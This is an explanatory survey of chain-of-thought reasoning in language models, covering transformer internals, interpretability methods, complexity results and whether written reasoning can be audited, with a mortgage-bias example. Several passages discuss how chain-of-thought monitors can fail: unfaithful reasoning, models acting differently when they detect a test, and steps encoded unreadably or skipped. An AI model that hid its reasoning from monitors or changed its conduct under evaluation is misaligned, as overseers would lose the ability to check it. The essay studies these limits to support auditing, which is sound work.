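# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: its internal mechanisms and whether they can be audited

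## What is a chain of thought, and what would auditing it involve?

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It tends to do better on hard problems if it writes out these steps first. The steps are in ordinary language, so people can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies already monitor these texts for misbehaviour, though nobody can yet reliably predict which kinds the monitors will catch.

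A bank might pass mortgage applications to such a model. The prompt lists the applicant's income, the size of the loan, the debt-to-income ratio and a few facts about the neighbourhood. The model writes some paragraphs about the high debt ratio and ends with a refusal. Both the applicant and an auditor would want to know whether the debt ratio was really the reason, and the written paragraphs are only one place to look for the answer.

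### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. The numbers that the network computes at each layer and token are its activations. Researchers call the running total at one token the residual stream.

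A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token it can look back on, scores how well they match, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one; it then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information to the running total. At the point in the loan prompt where the decision is due, one head might put most of its weight on the debt ratio and another on the neighbourhood. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result again, and much of the model's recall of facts seems to happen there. In slightly simplified notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state *h* after layer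 *l* is

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feed-forwardₗ

Each layer adds to the state instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that after the last layer, a matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

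During a single run, information moves only up through the layers and forward along the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can therefore get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then takes it in as input. They describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory for this reason. A model can also combine several facts within its activations and write down only the conclusion. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call this unwritten reasoning "implicit reasoning". DiffusionGemma drafts text in blocks rather than strictly token by token, but its reasoning still runs in order from one block to the next, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

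### Prompted chains and trained ones

The term comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples before a question, and the model imitated the format. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Without extra training, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried on a standard set of mathematical word problems. They claimed only that a chain suggests how the model *might* have reached its answer, and said that fully explaining the computation remained an open question.

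Developers later built reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training mostly rewards correct final answers, and in its pure form it lets the chain take whatever form helps. Korbak and colleagues think this affects how far the chain can be trusted. A prompted model was trained to write text that looks helpful and harmless, and its chain is under the same pressure as everything else it writes. A reasoning model's chain is under less of that pressure, so it may contain things that the training would have discouraged in an answer. In the loan case, a prompted model has in effect learned to write a respectable refusal letter. A reasoning model's chain might be a bit more like rough notes, although pressure on the final answer can affect the chain too.

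Developers often show users and outside auditors only a summary of the raw chain of thought, and a summary can omit a sentence that an auditor needs. It is not obvious that developers should publish the raw chain, though. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend it because, although users could then report problems, developers would also feel pressure to train the chain to look safe.

### Tools for looking inside

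Examining the computation behind the text requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's activations or weights as well as its inputs and outputs. The tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. With any of these tools, an auditor has to distinguish evidence that information is present in the activations from evidence that the model uses it. If the loan prompt states what share of the neighbourhood belongs to an ethnic minority, that number will almost certainly be somewhere in the activations, so finding it there is not evidence of discrimination.

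A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. An auditor could collect activations from a few thousand applications, label each by type of neighbourhood, and fit a linear function that predicts the label. Success would show that a simple function can extract the information, but not that any later layer does so, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Failure would show even less, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats it as poor evidence that the information is absent. Using a more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem, because it may infer things that the network never uses, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. One common precaution is to train the same probe on random labels as well, and to count only the difference between the two scores as evidence.

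The logit lens applies the model's final matrix, which produces token scores, to the state at a middle layer. This gives an estimate of the output at that point, and an auditor might find that "deny" already has the highest score halfway through the layers. But middle layers may not store information in the format the final matrix works on, so a garbled reading may mean very little. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and another, the Jacobian lens, accounts for how a state affects later outputs on average. Each lens shows what an observer can recover from the state, which may differ from what the network later uses.

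To show that a model uses information present in its activations, an auditor has to change something and watch the output. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. The auditor runs the refused application and a nearly identical approved one, copies the activations at one layer and token from the approved run into the refused run, and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it does, something at that location matters to the decision. If it doesn't, the location may still matter, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

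Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Removal can test a probe's finding. If *w* is the direction that the probe reads, the experimenter replaces the state *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, which erases the component of *h* along *w*, and checks whether the model's decisions change. The erasure can be imperfect and may also damage neighbouring information.

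In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tried addition on a task very close to the loan example. They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a name typical of White or of Black Americans. Approval rates were nearly equal, at 27.27% and 27.13%. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations, a vector *μ*, grew steadily through the layers and nearly disappeared at the last one. They then took White-name applications that the model had approved and added a multiple of *μ* to the state. In some middle layers, adding 40*μ* turned almost every approval into a refusal. Pushing in the opposite direction on refused applications with Black names had far less effect. Differences between names from the same group also had much weaker effects, so a change of name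 alone does not explain the result.

This is good evidence that the model carries a signal tied to race and that the signal *can* flip a decision, but it doesn't show that the signal did so in ordinary use. The equal approval rates suggest that on average it did not. By their figures, *μ* is about 1% of the size of the state, so 40*μ* is roughly 40% of it, probably far more than any change a different name would cause.

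Probes and steering require researchers to know what to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a recognisable concept or operation. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a dictionary of thousands or millions. A transcoder learns to reproduce a step of computation, typically what a feed-forward block does to its input, again with few features active at a time. Both can find features that nobody had thought to test for, but some of those features may play no causal role, and a concept's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. Tripathy and Buckmann found no feature for race in dictionaries of about 16,000 features, even though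 they had just flipped the same model's decisions.

An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Researchers use it to propose a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. For the refused loan, the graph might show a path from the debt ratio to the word "deny", and possibly another from the neighbourhood. Researchers usually compute the graph on a substitute model that has transcoders in place of the feed-forward blocks, so a path remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. Each graph also usually explains only one token. Barez and colleagues report that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is hard to analyse with current methods, which is a problem because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens.

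### Three kinds of evidence about one refusal

An auditor of the refused loan can examine what the model did, what it wrote and what it computed. Each supports a different claim.

Outputs are the easiest to test because doing so requires no access to the model's internals. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real American mortgage applications and built 8,373 pairs with identical finances, one version in a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly White one. Three of the four small open models they tested refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In New York, one model refused 54.7% of the versions in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the matched versions in mostly White ones. This supports the claim that changing the neighbourhood changes the decision, though the matched neighbourhoods could also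 differ slightly in relative income. Real lenders had refused every one of these applications, so the models' refusal rates do not apply to applicants in general.

When a model picks its tokens with some randomness, this kind of experiment supports a claim about the rate of refusals but not about any single refusal. Suppose the model refuses 50% of the time with some attribute in the prompt and 40% without it. By Bürger and colleagues' reasoning, the attribute must have contributed to at least (50 − 40)/50 of the refusals, or one in five, but the experiment cannot identify which ones. Agarwal and colleagues switched the randomness off, so a flipped pair in their data does link the change to a particular application.

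The written reasons show what justification the model gave, which can be useful to know in itself. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But where it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons, which an audit of decisions alone would have missed. Those reasons were not a chain of thought, because the prompt asked for the decision first and the reasons on the next line. A transformer writes in order, so the written reasons cannot have been steps towards the decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer and so could contribute to it, but it may still leave something out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's loan decisions shifted with a sentence about religion that the model seldom cited in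 its reasoning.

The internal computation could in principle show whether the neighbourhood helped produce this refusal, which is what the applicant cares about. Only an intervention on that run comes close to showing this, and only for the components that someone tested. A probe alone can show only that the model had the information.

### Faithfulness, monitorability and audit

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what produced the answer. If the chain cites the debt ratio but the neighbourhood determined the answer, the chain is unfaithful, whether or not anything like concealment was involved. No chain can report everything. Bürger and colleagues observe that a complete report would amount to a transcript of the whole computation. They ask only for the key factors, and concede that "key" has no precise definition.

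Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from the evidence available, such as its chain of thought. The property might be an influence (did the neighbourhood affect the decision?), a process (did the model work out the debt ratio along the way?) or an outcome (does the decision break the bank's rules?). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, and a chain can be monitorable without being faithful. If the phrase "this part of town" appeared before every improper refusal, a monitor could catch those refusals even if the rest of the reasoning was misleading. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads the chain with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Someone who knows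 the applicant's neighbourhood might guess many of the refusals without reading the reasoning, so the chain's contribution is only the improvement on that guess.

An audit examines a system against a stated criterion, using evidence that another party can check. For the loan model, the criterion might be that the make-up of the neighbourhood plays no part in decisions (legal requirements for lenders are a separate matter). This standard is stricter than the one research usually has to meet. A researcher can publish evidence that a direction in the activations can flip loan decisions, but an auditor has to determine whether it does so when the model is in use. The auditor also depends on tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

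How much an auditor could learn beyond the refusal letter therefore depends on three questions. What mechanisms produce a chain of thought and connect it to the answer? Does knowing these mechanisms make models more reliable on long tasks? And do they provide evidence that an auditor or regulator could rely on?

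## Why does writing out steps let a model solve harder problems?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no extra layers. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model runs through its layers again for each new token and can build on the tokens it has already written. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

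### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the prompt lists swaps by position. The model has to give the final order. With three swaps, a model that writes down the order after each one produces this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| places 1 and 2 | B C E D A |

Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Attention heads can fetch both, and a few layers can exchange two letters. The thousandth swap needs no more layers than the first, so the model can carry out *n* swaps as *n* shallow computations.

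A model that has to answer at once must do all its computation in one pass through its layers. It can merge swaps in parallel instead of applying them one at a time. Some layers could merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and swaps 3 and 4 into another, and later layers could merge the results. A thousand swaps would then take about ten rounds of merging. But the number of rounds still grows as log₂ *n* for a list of *n* swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

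He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a similar puzzle, in which each move is equivalent to an even number of swaps and 60 final orders are possible. Without a chain of thought, two-layer models could track about the first 8 moves, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110, even though the training supplied the correct running order at every position. Models that wrote the order after each move were right every time on lists of up to 128 moves. When the experimenters replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

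### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists study limits like this by treating a computation as a circuit of logic gates. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ contains many problems. Adding up a long list of numbers is one of them, because most of the work can happen in parallel.

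A larger class, NC¹, lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, though each gate takes at most two inputs. That is enough for the merging method above. The cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, because a fixed-depth solution to it would yield fixed-depth solutions to all the others, making the two classes the same. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists an even weaker claim as open: that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

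How this applies to transformers depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. With about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, everything that a single pass can compute lies in TC⁰. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*: with a fixed number of bits, a single pass stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates. Such a pass can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

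Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain adds at different lengths, assuming log *n* precision:

| Length of the chain for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | at most slightly more, with no known concrete problem where it helps |
| about *n* | anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup puzzle, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
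| any fixed power of *n* | exactly the problems in P |

The general result, for a chain of *t*(*n*) tokens, is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ T̃IME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²)

where CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many written tokens. On the left, *t* tokens are enough to simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. On the right, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The left half assumes idealised attention and a slightly non-standard normalisation step, while the right half holds with or without them.

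Feng and colleagues proved comparable results for school mathematics, using arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with log *n* precision, fixed depth and polynomial width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length in a single pass, and none can solve systems of linear equations of every size in a single pass. If the model writes out its steps, which can look much like a person's working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, whatever the size.

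Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, even at constant precision. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the next gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward block combines them to produce the next token. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so each input length requires a different network. Like the other positive results, this one shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

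### Two facts in one pass

Many questions need only two or three steps, which could fit within a single pass. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge", and then to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 of these two-hop queries and examined six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

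The Patchscopes method tests what an activation encodes by copying it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the encoded entity. With this method, John Lennon could typically be decoded in the early layers, at the last token of "Imagine". In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer first appeared at layer 16.9 on average, at the last token of the prompt. Between those layers, attention moved information from the song title to the end of the prompt, and blocking that route often changed the output.

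They then looked at queries that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared at a later layer in these failures than in the successes. The delay was three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but much smaller in some others. If the bridge appears late, the remaining layers may lack the fact about the spouse, which might be available only in earlier layers.

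Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They took the activation at one token from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the run continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. Back-patching does roughly what writing "John Lennon" would do, but inside the network, by returning a late result to the early layers. The experimenters tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if *any* pair gave the right answer, so the percentages are generous. They show that a repair existed, but not that anyone could have picked it in advance.

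The idea that models resolve one hop after another also fits longer questions less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. They think that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. This makes it hard to treat the order in which entities become readable as a record of the reasoning.

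Models can also skip the bridge. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in the training text, a model can connect them directly. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by dropping any query where the model still gave the answer without the song or the word "performer", which removed roughly 10% to 14% of the data. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed direct shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out shortcuts by training models on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

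Newer models can do more reasoning without writing out steps. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions this way, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a limit of around four or five hops for GPT-6 Astra when some of the facts are fairly rare, and two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its author suspects that Astra runs some layers more than once, which would add depth without adding text.

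### Steps also make tasks easier to learn

Writing out steps helps even on tasks that a single pass could handle, so depth can't be the whole explanation. With log *n* precision, for example, checking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s takes very little depth. But every digit affects the answer, so a model that uses all but one digit still does no better than guessing, and its training gives it little indication of what to change. Writing a running tally splits the task into steps that each depend only on the previous entry and one new digit. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) attributes part of the benefit of chains to this kind of limited dependence, which lets a transformer learn from fewer examples.

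Experiments by He and colleagues give good evidence for this. One of their puzzles has a fixed-depth solution, but models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy on 128 moves because training didn't find that solution. When models were trained to write the running order only after every few moves, accuracy stayed at chance. Insufficient depth is a poor explanation for that failure, at least where the gaps were short, because four-layer models could track about 30 moves in one pass when trained with a target for every move.

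Written steps give a model extra training targets as well as extra passes through the model, and Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They trained some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them write the results down and read them back. On adding numbers modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, the extra targets were enough for shallow models at moderate lengths. On rearranging five items, only models that wrote the steps did well, and the others mostly scored about 20%, the chance rate for picking one of five. The extra targets therefore help, but they can't replace the extra passes on a task that needs them.

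### Where steps help in practice

If steps mainly supply serial computation, they should help most when each result depends on the one before. Sprague and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a 2025 analysis of 20 benchmarks, summarised by Pan and colleagues. Prompting a model to write steps gave large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Elsewhere it helped far less and sometimes hurt performance, and on tests of knowledge or common sense it often made almost no difference. Pan and colleagues also cite work in which writing steps lowered accuracy on problems where deliberation makes people worse too, such as some intuitive judgements.

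This finding still seems to hold for mathematics. He et al. let four open reasoning models finish their chains, then replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These drops don't prove that the problems need more sequential computation than one forward pass can do. The same researchers also gave Qwen3 models their rearrangement puzzle in words. Without a chain, the models scored at most 3% even with only four moves, including on versions with a known fixed-depth solution. They had probably never learned to answer such questions directly.

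The gains may no longer be confined to mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues studied prompted chains, but developers now train models to write long chains for programming and other extended work. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning first. The best model could correctly answer questions that take people about three minutes half the time. The length of task, measured in human time, that models can handle without written steps has doubled roughly every year, but since GPT-4 the length they can handle with steps has grown about twice as fast. The figures for models with steps come from METR, an evaluator whose tasks are largely software engineering, so programming probably benefits too. The two sets of tasks differ too much to establish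 how large the benefit is.

### What an auditor can infer from the depth limit

Most of the theorems are about what some transformer could do with ideal weights, but a theorem by He and colleagues applies to any transformer, however it was trained. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that circuits of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If a model's chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling. So if the model does better than the ceiling with its chain, the chain's content must have contributed. For the cup puzzle, the ceiling still depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

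The theorem is of limited use to an auditor because it applies to sufficiently long inputs and doesn't give the number of swaps at which a particular commercial model must start writing out steps. Someone has to measure that number for each model, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it can change quickly. Many decisions that matter to people also need very little depth. To refuse a mortgage, a model may only have to compare a debt ratio with a limit, and the theory doesn't require it to write down that comparison, let alone any influence the neighbourhood had on its decision.

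Even where a model must write steps, they need not be readable or faithful. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and a model could label each order with an arbitrary word and get the same computational benefit. The argument that people can monitor necessary steps therefore needs further evidence about how models actually write.

Readable steps can still be too far apart to check. A monitor that reads a chain in a single pass has the same depth limit as the model, as He and colleagues point out. If the chain gives the order of the cups after every swap, the monitor can check all the lines in parallel. But if it jumps from the first swap to the thousandth, the monitor can't verify the jump without doing the missing serial work itself.

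## Which parts of the network carry out a reasoning step?

The theorems don't establish what training produces, so researchers have examined the internals of trained models to see what happens at each step. In the simplest models, it is fairly clear that attention heads fetch the next piece of input and a feed-forward block combines it with the previous result. In pretrained language models, researchers know much more about how the model fetches information than about how it combines it.

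### The iteration head

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on a few simple tasks. One was parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and works out whether the number of 1s is odd. After reading the whole string, it writes a running answer for each digit: 1 if the number of 1s up to and including that digit is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

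Not counting an opening token that names the task, the digits are at positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the running answers are at positions 6 to 9. To write the third answer, the model starts from the token at position 7, which holds the second answer, 1.

1. The head in the first layer puts its weight on the end marker and retrieves the marker's position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward block, together with the next head's query, uses the two positions to work out which digit is due: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
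3. The head in the second layer puts its weight on position 3 and retrieves the digit there, 1.
4. The second feed-forward block compares this digit with the previous answer, which the residual stream has carried up from the current token. It outputs 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Both are 1, so the model writes 0.

| Starting token | Digit due | Digit fetched | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
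| end marker at position 5 (counts as 0) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at position 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 at position 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 at position 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

This circuit stores its running result in the text it writes. The model writes the 0, reads it back as the token at position 8, and starts the next step from there. Cabannes and colleagues call the fetching mechanism an iteration head. It doesn't depend on the parity rule, so the same heads could work for any calculation that updates a running result one item at a time.

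Their tests support this account well. In the trained model, nearly all the attention went to the end marker in the first layer and to the matching digit in the second, whatever the digits were. Accuracy stayed perfect when the experimenters removed all other attention, and fell to near chance when they removed attention to either of these tokens. They also took a model trained only to copy digits and retrained just its second feed-forward block on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, so in that model the block could hold the whole parity rule. In other set-ups, parts of the attention layer and the output matrix also helped compute parity.

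Training doesn't always produce this circuit. Models with shorter lists of numbers at each token struggled with the subtraction. Some learned a workaround in which the first layer copied each digit onto its neighbour and the second layer attended to only every other position. A one-layer model learned to write correct running answers too, and it must have used a different method. Correct steps therefore don't show which circuit produced them, even on a task this small.

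### Neurons that track a state

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked more closely at the combining. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a rearrangement puzzle with 60 possible states, the same kind of puzzle that He and colleagues used. The model read the full list of moves, then wrote out the state after each one.

Researchers patched in activations from prompts with a different result and measured the change in the model's output. The first feed-forward block mattered at the token for the current move, and the last few feed-forward blocks mattered at the token just before the model's output. The last block produced 72% of the rise in the correct state's score. Individual attention heads had little effect, although some carried the current move to the position where the model used it.

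With 60 possible moves and 60 current states, there are 3,600 combinations, and 60 of them lead to any given new state. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the neurons in the last block were each active mainly on combinations that led to one particular new state. Combinations with the same result activated nearly the same neurons, and those with different results activated almost entirely separate ones. This is how a finite automaton behaves. It has a fixed list of states, its next state is determined by the current state and the next input, and it keeps no record of how it reached the current state.

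They also planted errors in the written chain to test whether the text serves as memory. An error in the latest state cut accuracy on the next one to 1.7%, while an error in an earlier state made almost no difference. When they added chains with such errors to the training data, accuracy recovered to 89.6%. Based on their probes, they suggest as a possible mechanism that this second model learned to retrieve the correct state from its earlier activations instead of from the text. If they are right, two models can write the same kind of chain while only one depends on the text, so an auditor would have to test each model for that dependence.

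The resemblance to an automaton has limits. A true automaton works equally well on lists of any length, but a version of the model trained on lists of up to 20 moves got 99% of 20-move lists right, 24% of 24-move lists and none of the 30-move lists.

### Parallel routes in Llama-2 7B

Pretrained models are harder to analyze because they learned thousands of tasks at once. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied Llama-2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. They used logic puzzles about made-up creatures so that the model couldn't answer from memory. A prompt might state that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, and then ask whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is a tumpus, and so on until it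 reaches the answer.

Researchers split a chain of thought into ten small tasks of three types: choosing what to write about next, copying a statement, and drawing a conclusion from two statements. They expected each type to have its own circuit, but the sets of attention heads overlapped heavily, and the heads they had picked out for drawing conclusions could handle all ten tasks. To check this, they replaced the output of the other heads with an average taken over other prompts. Depending on the task, they could replace the output of 475 to 663 of the 1,024 heads and still keep 88% to 100% of the original accuracy.

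The heads' function changed about halfway up the network, around layer 16. Lower heads mostly moved information between related words, such as "lempus" and "tumpus". The heads that wrote the next answer into the final position were all at layer 16 or above. Dutta and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each head's output. Lower heads' outputs tended to decode to words that often follow the current word in ordinary text, while higher heads' outputs tended to decode to words that follow it in the prompt. The lens evidence is weaker because some of what looks like associations learned in pretraining may be information in a format the lens can't read.

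At many steps, several heads wrote the same answer but took it from different places in the text. When the model is about to write that Max is a tumpus, "tumpus" appears in both the question and the sentence it has just written, and different heads took it from each. Some heads took it from the worked examples, where the same word had a different role. Heads used the written chain mainly when the model was drawing a conclusion, and used the question for most of the copying. The researchers traced these routes from attention patterns and the lens. They did not disable any heads, because others tend to take over when one is disabled. The study therefore shows where the answer came from but not how much each route contributed.

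The parallel routes probably matter more to an auditor than the layer number. In the loan example, the model can attend to the prompt at every token of its reasoning. An attention head could carry information about the neighbourhood straight from the prompt to the decision, even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

### What a step-by-step prompt changes in Pythia

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), studied features instead of heads. They compared two open models from EleutherAI, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, 6 layers) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters, 32 layers). Each model received school mathematics problems either alone or after three worked examples. The researchers collected activations from layer 2 at the last token and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each form of prompt.

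They then copied the values of some features from the run with worked examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, transferring the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually raised the log-probability. With the larger of two dictionary sizes, transferring two features was enough to raise it by over 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, the same transfer had erratic effects and often lowered the probability. They called this a "clear scale threshold" in their 2025 preprint. In the published version they describe only a contrast between these two scales, which is more accurate, since a threshold can't be located from two models.

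They also tried features chosen at random, which in the larger model often worked better than the same number of top-ranked features. The researchers report a rise from 1.2 to 4.3 in the model's confidence in correct answers. They attribute this to useful information being spread over many moderately active features, most of which are left out when only the top-ranked ones are used. If so, an auditor who inspected only the most active features would miss much of the useful information.

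The worked examples also made the larger model's activations sparser and its features a little easier to describe. A second language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions scored 0.056 on average with worked examples and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, so most features remained hard to describe either way. In the smaller model, the two averages were almost identical.

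Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They changed one token in one early layer, and they acknowledge that this doesn't trace any effect through the reasoning. Only one of the two prompts contains worked examples, so some of the gain could come from showing the model what an answer should look like rather than from calling for steps. That would also help to explain why random features did so well. Because the two dictionaries were separate, a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other, which makes a swap between them hard to interpret.

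### Small sets of heads with large effects

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested written steps more directly and in newer models, using five from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each problem lists facts and rules, labelled with letters and numbers. At every step, the model picks one or more known facts, then picks a rule that applies to them and adds the conclusion to its list of facts. The models' predictions were least certain at tokens that select a fact, settle whether to select another, or select a rule. Most of the other tokens were routine.

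For each of these decisions the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same length and format but a different correct choice. Let Δ be the score of the choice that is right for the original prompt minus the score of the choice that is right for the altered one. They ran the altered prompt, patched in some heads from the original run, and computed

share restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)

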